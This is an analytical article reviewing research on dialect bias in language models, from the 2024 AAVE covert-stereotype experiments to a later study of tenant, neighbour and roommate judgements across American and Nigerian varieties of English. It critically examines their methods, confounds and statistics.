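| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| All | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

T5 had no single token for "convicted" or "acquitted". It showed no overall difference in death sentences, and two of the smaller versions, RoBERTa base and T5 base, chose the death sentence more often for SAE.

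Before comparing two outcomes, the researchers adjusted each one for its probability when the prompt contained no tweet, so these percentages are not the rates at which the models would write each verdict. Suppose a model gives "death" 5 per cent and "life" 95 per cent without a tweet, and 6 and 94 per cent with one. This counts as a death sentence because the tweet made "death" more likely. The difference between dialects is therefore more meaningful than the percentage for either one.

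The overall figures also mix paired and unpaired tweets. On the paired tweets, the gaps were 8.5 percentage points for convictions and 3 for death sentences. On the unpaired tweets, they were 2.7 and 8.5 points. For death sentences, the 3-point gap is the better estimate of the effect of dialect, because the unpaired tweets also differ in topic.

In Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, Jurafsky says the models "generate text with terrible stereotypes". That claim goes further than the experiment, which compared the probabilities of words the researchers had chosen in advance. The researchers didn't have the models write out verdicts, partly because RoBERTa is not designed to generate text and partly because they would have had to trick some models into answering. A model's written explanation of a verdict might also have misrepresented what caused it.

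### Model size and human feedback

Larger models generally have less trouble with dialect, so the researchers checked whether larger models were also less prejudiced. They measured each model's familiarity with AAVE by its perplexity on AAVE tweets. A perplexity of 100 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones. The largest GPT2 was more familiar with AAVE than the smallest, with a perplexity of 296 compared with 460. But its covert stereotypes were about as strong, at 0.089 compared with 0.087.

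In the other models, the strength of covert prejudice rose with size, from 0.118 to 0.166 in RoBERTa and from 0.005 to 0.113 in T5. Hofmann and colleagues see a clear trend towards more covert and less overt prejudice in larger models. The evidence better supports the conclusion that increasing size did not solve the problem, because the trend depends partly on comparing different model families, and the largest size class contains only GPT3.5, which was also the only model compared that had human-feedback training.

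In that kind of training, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. To test its effect, the researchers compared GPT3.5 with GPT3, an earlier model trained without it:

| Measure | GPT3 | GPT3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Overt favourability | −0.221 | 1.047 |
| Covert stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |
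| Covert favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 |

The *Nature* article prints GPT3's overt favourability without the minus sign it has in the preprint, but the negative figure fits the reported test statistic better. Both overt measures improved significantly, while neither covert measure changed significantly. Feedback training therefore appears to have widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes by making the overt ones more favourable. The comparison does not establish the article's further claim that models trained this way show stronger covert prejudice.

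Two models are weak evidence about a training method. GPT3.5 was also a later model, so other changes in its training may have contributed. "We don't have a solution yet," King said in the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. In their *Nature* commentary, *AI responds with racism to African American English*, Blodgett and Talat (2024) are a little more hopeful, suggesting that other kinds of feedback, or other ways of involving people, might work better.

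### The same tweets on later models

Kondapally and colleagues ran the paired tweets through Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. All three still rated the SAE versions more favourably on average. The differences were mostly small to moderate when each prompt contained one tweet, and generally grew when it contained both versions.

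In a further test, the prompt named the dialect of each tweet. In side-by-side comparisons, this increased the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and the small GPT-4. Kondapally and colleagues present the result as contrary to the 2024 finding that models respond more favourably in overt tests. But the 2024 prompt named a race and contained no tweet, whereas the 2026 prompt included both the AAVE tweet and its label. A model could praise Black people in general and still mark down a tweet labelled AAVE.

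This result is good evidence that the bias persisted beyond the 2024 models. However, the same imperfect translations could affect both studies, so the result is not independent evidence that dialect alone causes the bias.

### Prompts in standard English

Every prompt in the 2024 study is in SAE, so an AAVE quotation creates a switch in dialect, while an SAE quotation does not. Novelists and journalists who write in SAE have often quoted people in dialect to make them seem comic, uneducated or threatening. A model that learned from such writing might predict an unflattering description after any such switch. The experiment would then measure how narrators treat people who speak differently from them, rather than a specific association with AAVE.

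The most direct check would be to write prompts in both AAVE and SAE and put AAVE and SAE tweets into each. If the models still associated the AAVE tweets with worse adjectives inside an AAVE prompt, the mismatch could not be the whole explanation. Hofmann and colleagues did not run this test, but they ran several controls with SAE prompts, mostly on GPT2, RoBERTa and T5. The table gives the average stereotype strength in those three models, always relative to SAE text.

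| Text | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|
| AAVE tweets | 0.097 |
| SAE tweets with random errors | 0.048 |
| Stories in AAVE | 0.029 |
| Stories in Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| Stories in Indian English | 0.006 |
| Phrases like "she be drinking" | 0.111 |
| Phrases with "finna" | 0.070 |
| Phrases with "fixin to" | 0.033 |
| Phrases like "he am going" | −0.005 |

Mismatch with the SAE prompt cannot by itself explain the results, because all of these texts clash with it but have very different effects. The stories are especially useful because the same 226 passages appear in all three dialects. AAVE evoked the stereotypes about twice as strongly as Appalachian English, and Indian English had no clear effect overall. "Fixin to", a Southern expression with the same meaning as "finna", had about half its effect.

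The researchers did not equalise the number of dialect features across the stories, so the Appalachian and Indian English ones may depart less from SAE than the AAVE ones do. This weakens the comparison between dialects because, in a separate test, sentences with at least three AAVE features evoked the stereotypes more than twice as strongly as sentences with one.

The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. In RoBERTa, Indian English scored 0.046, almost as high as AAVE at 0.053. In T5, the AAVE stories had no statistically clear effect. The overall difference between AAVE and Appalachian English is barely significant by the usual test. That test treats 90 combinations of model and prompt as separate observations, although many are versions of one model answering nearly identical questions, so the true uncertainty is greater.

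Stereotype strength also measures only the 1933 stereotype of African Americans. A model might be biased against speakers of Indian English in quite different ways, and this control would miss that. The control supports the claim that the models connect AAVE with stereotypes of African Americans, but it does not show that they treat other dialects fairly.

The controls therefore answer only part of the objection. They show that a switch of dialect does not by itself produce the full effect, but models may still have learned a pattern specific to SAE narrators quoting AAVE speakers, which only prompts written in AAVE could test. The distinction might not matter much to someone applying for an apartment, since a landlord's software could well surround the applicant's message with instructions in SAE.

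### Unfamiliar text

The models had more trouble predicting AAVE than SAE, which may have changed the probabilities they assigned to the words that followed. Those changes need not reflect dialect bias. For example, if unfamiliar text made every adjective 10 per cent less probable, every score would fall even though the model was no more biased against the writer.

That kind of uniform change doesn't affect stereotype strength, which subtracts one group of adjectives from another, but it can affect the average score for occupations. That average was −0.046, which Hofmann and colleagues take to mean that the models were less likely to associate AAVE speakers with any job. But the models may only have shifted some probability from job titles to other words that could follow "The person is a". The prestige result is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares occupations with one another.

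An uneven shift is harder to rule out. Unfamiliar text could make a model less certain, spreading its probability more evenly across words and making rare words more probable relative to common ones. If insults were rarer than compliments after these prompts, they would gain probability relative to compliments without any prejudice against the dialect.

To test whether the models were only reacting to unfamiliar text, the researchers randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words and characters in the SAE tweets, changing about a quarter of the words. The garbled tweets were much harder for the models to predict than the AAVE tweets. GPT2's perplexity was 882 on the garbled tweets and 339 on the AAVE ones. If unfamiliarity were the cause, the garbled tweets should have evoked the stereotypes more strongly than the AAVE tweets, but they did so only half as strongly.

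Half the effect is still a lot for text with no dialect in it. In GPT2 and RoBERTa, the garbled tweets had nearly two thirds of the effect of AAVE, though in T5 they had only about a seventh. Hofmann and colleagues explain that random errors can imitate AAVE, for instance by dropping "is" or the final "g" of a word. That probably accounts for some of the effect, but they did not measure how much. A general bias against text that looks wrong could account for the rest. The test may also understate the effect of unfamiliarity, because a badly garbled tweet gives a model less information about its writer.

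The phrase tests avoid most of these problems. The researchers compared short phrases such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking", which contain no slurs and match closely in meaning. All eight AAVE features tested evoked the stereotypes on average. Habitual "be" had the strongest effect, at 0.111, and a missing "-s", as in "she sing", had the weakest, at 0.013. Across the three models, 20 of the 24 results were statistically significant. "He am going", which is just as wrong in SAE and easy to understand but is not a feature of AAVE, did not evoke the stereotypes.

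This is the study's best evidence that the models respond to AAVE itself and not merely to strange or incorrect English. It would be stronger with more than one invented error, since "he am going" may be unusual in some other way. The study therefore answers the objection about unfamiliar text better than the one about prompts, but not completely. Its answer also comes from models that were already old in 2024. Of the controls, only the test of how many AAVE features a sentence contained included GPT3.5, and none included GPT4.

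## How the award-winning study was designed

Abdullah and Orji created 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in SAE, AAVE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They gave the sentences to ten open-weight models and asked about the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. They measured how strongly each model associated the speaker with adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady". This produced over half a million scores, according to Dalhousie News.

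The 2024 experiment used more texts (2,019 pairs of tweets), but its main comparison covered only two dialects. The award-winning study used four versions of each sentence, which allows six comparisons between varieties instead of one. The Nigerian versions are the main advance on the earlier design.

### Sentences with the same meaning

A difference in a model's response can be attributed to dialect only if the four versions match in both meaning and tone. Orji told Dalhousie News that because the versions mean the same thing, any difference "has to come from the dialect and nothing else". But "I would be grateful if you could show me the flat" is more formal than the Pidgin "Abeg, show me di flat", although both make the same request. A model biased towards formal wording would favour the first sentence even without any bias against Pidgin. A fairer comparison would pair the Pidgin sentence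 with an equally casual one in SAE, such as "Can you show me the place, please?"

Researchers can produce matching versions in several ways. Native speakers write the most natural sentences, but slowly. A program that swaps dialect features, such as "ain't" for "isn't", is consistent but can miss context. A language model translates quickly but may add the stereotypes the experiment is meant to detect.

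*EnDive*, a set of tests for language models in five dialects, shows how researchers can check such translations. Its developers had a model translate SAE texts using examples that native speakers had verified, then asked people to rate the results. The average ratings for faithfulness, fluency and formality were all at least 6.02 out of 7. Rating formality would help with the problem of tone, although a high average can hide a few bad translations. Four versions of 260 sentences make only 1,040, so speakers of each variety could realistically check every one.

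The developers also removed translations that were nearly identical to the original. This choice is difficult in a study of two standard varieties, because many ordinary sentences, such as "I have a steady job", are the same in SAE and Nigerian Standard English. A model gives identical sentences identical scores, so including them reduces the average gap. If half the pairs were identical and the other half showed a gap of 6 points, the average gap would be 3. Leaving out identical pairs would measure the effect of distinctively Nigerian features more clearly, but would exaggerate how often those features appear in a Nigerian applicant's writing.

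Pidgin is also harder to test because it has no standard spelling. The BBC launched a news website in West African Pidgin in 2017, and Wikipedia accepted Naija as one of its languages in 2022. Readers of one can understand the other, but Adelani and colleagues note linguistic and social differences between the two written forms. Anyone who writes Pidgin test sentences therefore has to choose a form. A spelling closer to English might be easier for a model to process, or might make the writer seem more educated. Testing some of the sentences in two spellings would show how much the choice affects the results.

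The versions also need to mean the same thing to the model, not just to human readers. *The Dialect Tax* (2026), which traces performance gaps between dialects through the stages of building and using a model, found that models recognise matching SAE and dialect texts as equivalent. Misunderstanding is therefore less likely to explain all the differences in how models judge speakers, though models may still misread individual words, such as "chop", which means "eat" in Pidgin.

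### Ten open-weight models

Abdullah and Orji used models with open weights, so they could get the probability of every adjective, which Hofmann and colleagues did not have for GPT-4. With open weights, researchers can also measure how predictable each sentence is to a model, which helps separate bias from unfamiliarity.

Open weights also make the experiment easier to repeat, because a downloaded model stays the same, whereas a company can change or withdraw a commercial chatbot at any time. However, the results apply directly only to the models tested. A closed model might have a similar bias, since it also learns from human writing, but its developers may have trained it differently.

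Testing ten models makes it less likely that the results reflect one developer's decisions, but the tests aren't fully independent, because models often learn from much of the same text. The results for individual models are as important as the average, because gaps in opposite directions can offset each other. If seven models rated Pidgin speakers 4 points lower than SAE speakers and three rated them 6 points higher, the average gap would be only 1 point, even though every model rated the two groups at least 4 points apart.

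### Tenant, neighbour and roommate

Housing appealed to Abdullah partly because its relationships vary in closeness. A landlord may rarely see a tenant, while neighbours run into each other and roommates live together. He told Smith that they wanted to see whether the bias changes when the relationship becomes more personal.

Social scientists have long asked people similar questions. In the 1920s the sociologist Emory Bogardus asked Americans how close a relationship they would accept with members of various groups, from having them visit the country to having them marry into the family. Someone happy to work with members of a group may still not want one as a son-in-law, so a question about work alone would miss part of the prejudice.

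A language model may have learned how people write about those they live near. If it has learned their reluctance to live with people they look down on, its bias should grow from tenant to neighbour to roommate. If it has mainly learned landlords' suspicion of applicants, the bias could be greatest for tenants. A general association between a dialect and bad character would probably produce a similar bias in all three roles.

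The roles differ in ways other than closeness. A tenant owes rent, so a prompt about tenants may make money more relevant, while one about roommates may make tidiness or noise more relevant. A model that associated a dialect with poverty but not with untidiness might show more bias against tenants than roommates for that reason alone. The neighbour role is unusual because people rarely choose their neighbours. The tenant role most resembles a decision that a company might automate, and it is also the most similar to the telephone audits of landlords.

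Whether bias grows with closeness can also depend on how the researcher measures it, as these invented probabilities for the word "reliable" show:

| Role | After SAE | After Pidgin | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 4% | 2% | 2 points | 2 |
| Roommate | 1% | 0.4% | 0.6 points | 2.5 |

The bias is smaller for roommates when measured by the difference but larger when measured by the ratio. The ratio is better for comparing roles because "reliable" is less common for roommates in this example, whatever the dialect, and that alone makes the difference smaller. The log-ratio score in the 2024 experiment has the same advantage. The difference is more useful for estimating how often a chatbot's users would see the word.

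### Adjectives and half a million scores

The positive adjectives included "reliable", "trustworthy" and "capable", and the negative ones included "shady", "corrupt" and "unstable". These traits matter more to a landlord than some of those in the 2024 experiment, such as "musical" and "religious", so a model's bias about them is more likely to harm an applicant's chances.

However, it is harder to tell which stereotype is involved from words like these, because people may call anyone they look down on "unreliable", whatever the person's race. "Corrupt" and "shady" may be more informative, because corruption and email fraud are common stereotypes of Nigeria. If a model associated both Nigerian varieties with those two words much more than with "unstable", a national stereotype would be a better explanation than low prestige. An average over all the negative adjectives would hide that pattern.

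The headline figure of half a million is easier to interpret once it is broken down. The number of combinations of sentence group, variety, model and role is

260 × 4 × 10 × 3 = 31,200.

Half a million scores divided by 31,200 combinations is just over 16 each. If every combination had the same number of scores, each had at least 17, because 16 would give only 499,200. Researchers can easily get that many from one sentence, since each adjective has its own probability and they can also vary the wording of a prompt.

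The half a million scores measure the models' associations. They are not decisions about applicants, although Dalhousie News calls them "AI judgments". They are also not independent, because many come from the same sentences. If the scores are spread evenly over four varieties, the researchers can make 125,000 comparisons between Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, one for each combination of sentence group, model, role and adjective. That is about 481 comparisons per sentence group, and a Pidgin version that is accidentally ruder than the others in its group can distort all of them.

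Statisticians have a standard formula for how much information remains when measurements come in groups of equal size:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Here *N* is the total number of comparisons, *m* is the number in each group, and *ρ* is the correlation between comparisons from the same group. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.05, the 125,000 comparisons would be equivalent to about 5,000 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 1,300. If comparisons within each group were perfectly correlated, they would be equivalent to 260.

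A few hundred independent comparisons can reveal a moderate bias, so 260 sentence groups may well be enough. But treating all half a million scores as independent would make the results seem far more certain than they are. The formula also accounts only for repeated use of the same sentences. Conclusions about language models in general still depend on ten models, and adding more adjectives would not increase that number.

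### Race or prestige

The study also compares Nigerian Standard English with Pidgin because comparing only SAE with AAVE cannot separate the effect of race from the effect of prestige. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba describes Nigerian English as common among the educated elite, a status Pidgin lacks. If prestige affects a model's output, the model should describe speakers of Nigerian Standard English more favourably than speakers of Pidgin.

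Two other explanations are possible. One is that a model gives worse descriptions after unfamiliar text. The other is that it reacts to signs that a speaker is foreign. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, point out that discrimination by dialect can stand in for xenophobia as well as for racism or class prejudice. The table shows how a model would describe speakers if only one explanation were true:

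| Explanation | SAE | AAVE | Nigerian Standard English | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial association | Favourably | Unfavourably | Unfavourably | Unfavourably |
| Prestige | Favourably | Unfavourably | Favourably, or slightly less so | Unfavourably |
| Unfamiliarity | Favourably | Less favourably | Favourably, or slightly less so | Least favourably |
| Foreignness | Favourably | Favourably | Unfavourably | Unfavourably |

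Nigerian Standard English is the best test of whether race or prestige explains the bias. Its speakers should fare about as badly as speakers of AAVE and Pidgin if race alone explains it, and nearly as well as speakers of SAE if prestige alone does.

How close Nigerian Standard English and Standard American English (SAE) are in prestige depends on whose idea of prestige the model has learned. Fleisig and colleagues count Nigerian English among the minoritised varieties and say that standard American and British English have the most prestige worldwide. A model trained mainly on American writing might therefore rank Nigerian Standard English below SAE because of prestige, even though it is the prestigious variety in Nigeria. A moderate gap between the two would not by itself prove racial bias.

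### Several causes at once

A model could easily respond to race, prestige and foreignness together. Suppose it lowers a speaker's score by *R* points for being Black, *P* for using a low-prestige variety and *F* for being foreign. If these penalties simply add up, the gaps between SAE and the other varieties are:

| Variety | Gap from SAE |
|---|---|
| African American Vernacular English | *R* + *P* |
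| Nigerian Standard English | *R* + *F* |
| Nigerian Pidgin | *R* + *P* + *F* |

The three gaps determine the three penalties. The low-prestige penalty, *P*, is the Pidgin gap minus the Nigerian Standard English gap. The foreignness penalty, *F*, is the Pidgin gap minus the AAVE gap. The race penalty, *R*, is the sum of the AAVE and Nigerian Standard English gaps minus the Pidgin gap. For example, if the gaps were 5 points for AAVE, 3 for Nigerian Standard English and 7 for Pidgin, *P* would be 4 points, *F* would be 2 and *R* would be 1.

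Comparing only SAE and AAVE would show a combined 5-point penalty for race and prestige, but not how much each contributes. Adding the Nigerian varieties makes it possible to separate the two effects if three assumptions hold: the model treats African Americans and Nigerians alike as Black, AAVE and Pidgin have equally low prestige, and neither penalty makes the other worse. A model that penalized only Black speakers of low-prestige varieties would violate the last assumption.

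Testing a low-prestige variety that people associate mainly with white Americans would help to show whether models penalise AAVE because of prestige or race. Appalachian English, which Hofmann and colleagues included in their controls, is a good candidate. If a model penalised it as heavily as AAVE, prestige would be a likelier explanation than race. If the penalty were much smaller, race would probably play a part, alone or in combination with low prestige.

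### Recognising a Nigerian speaker

A model can react to a speaker's Nigerian origin only if the text reveals it. Pidgin clearly does, but Nigerian Standard English may not, since much of it looks like any other standard English when written. A model that mistook a Nigerian sentence for an American or British one would describe the speaker favourably even if it was strongly biased against Nigerians. Good scores for Nigerian Standard English are therefore weak evidence against racial bias unless the model recognises it as Nigerian.

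The same problem affects the comparison between the two Nigerian varieties. Pidgin could score worse because of its low prestige or because it more clearly indicates a Nigerian speaker. In the second case, the calculation above would count part of the penalty for race or foreignness as a penalty for low prestige.

Researchers using the matched guise technique often ask listeners where they think each speaker comes from. Purnell and colleagues, for example, tested whether listeners could identify Baugh's dialects. With a language model, researchers can ask where the writer is from, or measure the probability the model assigns to "Nigeria" as the answer. If a model identified most of the Nigerian Standard English sentences correctly and still described their writers as favourably as it described SAE writers, a bias against Nigerians would be much less likely.

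### Unfamiliarity

Unfamiliarity is harder to separate from prestige, because both would lead a model to favour the two standard varieties. In the numerical example, the 4-point penalty for low prestige could equally be a penalty for unfamiliar text that falls on AAVE and Pidgin but not on Nigerian Standard English, and the three gaps would not change. If Pidgin were less familiar than AAVE, the extra penalty on Pidgin would look like a penalty for foreignness.

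Ogbuokiri told Brock University that someone who hears Pidgin for the first time might not understand it but would get to know it by spending time with a speaker. Models likewise learn a variety through exposure, but their training data contain far more SAE than Pidgin.

Models may be more familiar with Nigerian English than its small share of online writing suggests, because companies have hired people in Nigeria to provide feedback for post-training. *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) examines whether these workers influenced the style of Meta's Llama models. It compares Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because a major Nigerian provider of this work shut down between their releases. Researchers should therefore measure a model's familiarity with each variety instead of inferring it from the number of speakers or the amount of published text.

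One way to test whether unfamiliarity with Pidgin explains a model's negative descriptions of its writers is to use perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for the model to predict. If the model described the writers of predictable Pidgin sentences as negatively as the writers of less predictable ones, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation. More negative descriptions for the less predictable sentences would be ambiguous, because those sentences may also contain more Pidgin features and so give a stronger impression of low prestige or foreignness.

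Altered SAE sentences can help separate bias against Pidgin from bias against unfamiliar wording. Hofmann and colleagues used random errors for this purpose, but unusual sentences without errors might be better, because a model may also be biased against mistakes. Researchers could use rare words or old-fashioned phrasing to write SAE sentences with the same perplexity as the Pidgin versions. If the Pidgin sentences still led to worse descriptions, unfamiliarity could not be the whole cause.

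## What the study found and what follows from it

Abdullah and Orji found that language models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes when judging people as possible tenants, neighbours or roommates. This extends the 2024 result to housing and to traits that matter to landlords. The scores show associations, such as the probability of "unreliable" after a Pidgin sentence. Dalhousie News makes a stronger claim, describing them as showing how heavily each model relied on particular traits in its judgements. To show reliance, a researcher would have to change the association and see whether the model's decision changed too.

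A general finding that models attach different stereotypes to dialects does not show which variety fared worst, how large the gaps were or whether they were larger for roommates than for tenants. It also does not show whether race or prestige explains the difference, because racial association, prestige, unfamiliarity and foreignness would each lead a model to describe some speakers less favourably than others.

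Both authors argue that any difference must come from the dialect, because the four versions of each sentence mean the same thing. Whether that follows depends on how closely the versions match in other ways and on what counts as part of a dialect.

### Meaning, tone and formality

Two sentences can have the same meaning and still give different impressions of the writer. Satyam Kumar Navneet, Joydeep Chandra and Yong Zhang measured a related problem in a paper for CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. According to SmarterArticles' *Kindly Do the Needful* (2026), they studied how language models rewrite texts written in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. Across 22,350 outputs, the models removed an average of 10.26 per cent of the cultural markers, such as politeness conventions and idioms. Similarity in meaning between the original and rewritten texts averaged 0.748,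 where 1 means identical.

SmarterArticles calls that similarity high, but that is hard to judge without knowing how two careful human translations would score on the same measure. The result is still a warning that a researcher who checks test sentences only for meaning could approve a version that is no longer polite.

Courtesy lost in translation could bias the results in either direction. If a researcher starts with a polite Nigerian sentence and rewrites it in SAE, the SAE version may be more abrupt. A model that favours courtesy would then rate the SAE speaker lower, and the study would underestimate any bias against the Nigerian speaker. Starting in SAE and translating into very casual Pidgin would have the opposite effect. Researchers could detect the problem by starting some sentence groups in each variety, since the gap between varieties shouldn't depend on which version was written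 first.

Native speakers can also correct such differences instead of only rating the sentences. *EnDive* mentions AraDiCE, a set of tests in Arabic dialects for which native speakers edited machine translations. Researchers could also ask people who don't know the study's purpose to rate the politeness of each version, then check whether the gap remains in the groups where those ratings match.

However, politeness conventions are part of how people use a dialect. A Nigerian applicant might write "Kindly send me the address" where an American would write "Can you send me the address?" Replacing "kindly" would make the two sentences more similar in tone, but the first would no longer represent how that applicant writes. If the word stayed, researchers couldn't tell whether a model was reacting to the formality or to other features of Nigerian English.

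Natural wording is better for predicting how applicants would fare, because a chatbot would respond to their whole message, while a closer match is better for showing why a model prefers one speaker. If the translations are natural, Abdullah and Orji can reasonably attribute a difference to the way each group writes, but they would need stricter controls to attribute it to grammar and vocabulary alone.

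A model's response to AAVE may also depend on the kind of text it learned the dialect from. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American language in training data, notes that developers may collect hip hop lyrics from websites without labeling them as lyrics. Lyrics do not necessarily reflect natural speech. A model that had learned AAVE partly from songs about violence might associate violence with an AAVE speaker asking about rent. This would harm the speaker as much as any other bias, but neither race nor prestige would fully explain it. Researchers could test for this by telling the model that each sentence comes from an email to a landlord. If the gap shrank, the association with lyrics might be part of the cause.

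### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

A poor translation can distort the gap between SAE and Pidgin in each role without distorting how that gap changes from role to role. Suppose some of the Pidgin sentences are accidentally rude, which adds 2 points to the average gap in every role. True gaps of 3 points for tenants, 4 for neighbours and 6 for roommates would then appear as 5, 6 and 8, but the measured increase from tenant to roommate would still be the correct 3 points.

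Translation errors are therefore less of a problem for testing whether bias grows with closeness than for measuring its size. But if a model penalized rudeness more in a roommate than in a tenant, which is plausible, some of the increase would come from those errors.

Translation errors are also unlikely to explain differences between models, because all ten were given the same sentences. But using the same sentences makes agreement between models weaker evidence of bias. If all ten described Pidgin speakers unfavourably, they might share a bias against Pidgin, or they might all be responding to the same rude sentences. Adding more models would not settle the question, but testing new sentences by different writers would help.

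### Nigerian Standard English in writing

A small gap between SAE and Nigerian Standard English means little if models cannot tell the two apart. Models can react to written Nigerian English. Agbeleoba gave GPT-4 four news texts, each in a standard English and a Nigerian English version. GPT-4 rated the Nigerian versions as less professional and described some of their local features as informalities or errors. Four texts are too few to show how common this is, and ordinary sentences about housing may contain fewer such features.

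Many differences between the two varieties are in how often a feature occurs. Chooi compares the output of Llama models with Nigerian and American English by measuring how often pairs of neighbouring words occur in large collections of text. A difference that is clear across a million words may not be visible in any one sentence, and the models in Abdullah and Orji's study judged single sentences.

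If a model recognises only some of the sentences as Nigerian, the average gap could hide a strong bias against the speakers of those sentences. Researchers could reveal it by reporting the gap separately for the sentences the model recognises. Even then, the gap might arise because the model mistook a Nigerian usage for an error, as GPT-4 did, and marked the writer down for carelessness. That would also be unfair, but it would not require a stereotype about Nigerians.

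### Spelling and speech

Written sentences convey some varieties' pronunciation better than others. Standard spelling hides the accents of people who write in SAE or Nigerian Standard English. "She be working" shows AAVE grammar but little of the speaker's pronunciation. Pidgin spellings such as "di" for "the" do indicate pronunciation, so the Pidgin sentences may carry signs of accent that the other three versions lack. These spellings could explain part of any gap between Pidgin and the other varieties.

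Conversely, a model that treats the two standard varieties alike in writing might not do so in speech. When researchers at the University of Washington had Google and OpenAI models score spoken interviews and tests, Chinese and Nigerian speakers got lower marks than American and British ones. Schlosser (2026) reports in *Accent bias* that every speaker read the same script, so word choice cannot explain the difference. Like Baugh's telephone calls, this experiment tests for a bias that written sentences mostly cannot reveal. A company that wants a model to answer its phone would have to test it with recordings.

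### What half a million scores can establish

The half a million scores are not independent, because they come from only 260 sentence groups and ten models. This increases the standard error of any average, which is roughly how far the estimate is likely to be from the true value. For the average gap between two varieties, a simple formula is

standard error = √(*S*²/260 + *M*²/10 + *E*²/125,000).

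*S* measures how much the gap varies between sentence groups, *M* how much it varies between models, and *E* the remaining variation between individual comparisons. All three are standard deviations. Each pair of varieties has about 125,000 comparisons.

Suppose that negative adjectives are about 10 per cent more probable after Pidgin than after Nigerian Standard English, an average log ratio of 0.10. Suppose also that *S* is 0.5, *M* is 0.15 and *E* is 1. These are invented values. The true gap usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, which gives these ranges:

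| Assumption | Standard error | Likely range of the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| All 125,000 comparisons are independent | 0.003 | 0.094 to 0.106 |
| Sentences vary, but only these ten models matter | 0.031 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Sentences and models both vary | 0.057 | −0.01 to 0.21 |

The first range is far too narrow. The second suits a claim about the ten models tested, and it still shows a bias against Pidgin speakers. The third suits a claim about open-weight models in general, but it includes zero, so these results would not establish a general bias. With only ten models, the proper range would be slightly wider than the third.

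Doubling the number of adjectives would leave the last two standard errors almost unchanged. Doubling the sentence groups to 520 would reduce the last one from 0.057 to 0.052, while doubling the models to 20 instead would reduce it to 0.046. In this example, a researcher who wanted to draw conclusions about models in general would gain most by testing more models.

Kondapally and colleagues ran each tweet five times and used the majority vote as its score. This reduces random variation in a model's answers without counting the same tweet as five separate pieces of evidence.

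Counting how many models favour each variety gives a rougher check. If there were no general tendency, each model would be equally likely to favour either one. All ten would then favour the same variety in only about one in 500 studies, but at least eight would do so in about one in nine, so eight out of ten would be much weaker evidence than it might sound.

Those odds assume the models are independent, but developers often train them on much of the same text and clean it in similar ways. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), citing earlier research, says filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate amount of AAVE. AAVE makes up 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major datasets. If ten models behaved like four independent ones, all ten would agree in about one in eight studies even if models had no general tendency.

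Making many comparisons also raises the risk of false positives. Ten models, three roles and six pairs of varieties produce 180 average gaps. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about nine of these would look statistically significant by chance even if no model had any bias. This matters for a claim that models "can" show bias, because one striking gap might be enough to support it.

Shuffling the dialect labels can guard against this. The researcher randomly decides for each sentence group whether to swap the "Pidgin" and "SAE" labels on all its scores. After doing this for every group, the researcher recalculates the gaps and records the largest. Repeating the process thousands of times shows how large the biggest gap tends to be when the labels are meaningless. A gap in the original data that exceeds nearly all the recorded gaps is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the researcher swaps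 whole groups, the method does not treat scores from the same sentence as independent. It cannot detect bad translations, because a gap caused by a consistent difference in tone would pass the test as easily as one caused by dialect.

### From ten open-weight models to commercial chatbots

Abdullah and Orji asked their models only about housing. Dalhousie News also mentions companies that screen job applicants and clinics that decide which patients to see first. A model that associated Pidgin with "shady" might well be unfair to job applicants too. But a clinic's decision would depend more on whether the model took a patient's symptoms seriously, and we can't infer much about that from the adjectives it chose for tenants.

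Results from ten open-weight models can't show how biased closed models are, and most people in late 2026 use closed models. Even open-weight models differ greatly from one another. In the CHI study, Mistral-7B removed 20.5 per cent of cultural markers when rewriting texts, and Qwen3-8B removed 3.5 per cent. *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models* (Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari, 2025) found that models were more likely to label AAVE text as negative in sentiment, and that Llama 3.1 8B did so more than the others tested.

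In the invented figures for Pidgin, the average gap is 0.10 and the standard deviation between models is 0.15, so the gap in an eleventh open-weight model could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.42. Pidgin speakers would fare worse on average, but that model might still favour them.

Closed models may differ in more than their training. A commercial chatbot usually runs with instructions and filters that its users don't see, and a rental company would add its own instructions. Any of these could reduce a bias, increase it or keep it out of the written answers.

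Closed models may be biased too. GPT-4 marked down Nigerian English in Agbeleoba's test, and the University of Washington researchers found accent bias in models from Google and OpenAI. According to the German broadcaster DW, a study of German dialects that included OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.1 found that models stereotyped dialect speakers in nearly all its tests. These studies used other tasks, and one used another language, so they cannot show how a current chatbot would judge a prospective tenant who writes in Pidgin.

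Orji told Smith that organisations should test a model on their users' dialects before releasing it to the public. This advice does not depend on generalising from one model to another, because a rental company that followed it would be testing its actual product, with all the instructions and filters in place. The company could find out whether the product treated people differently without first settling whether race or prestige was the cause.

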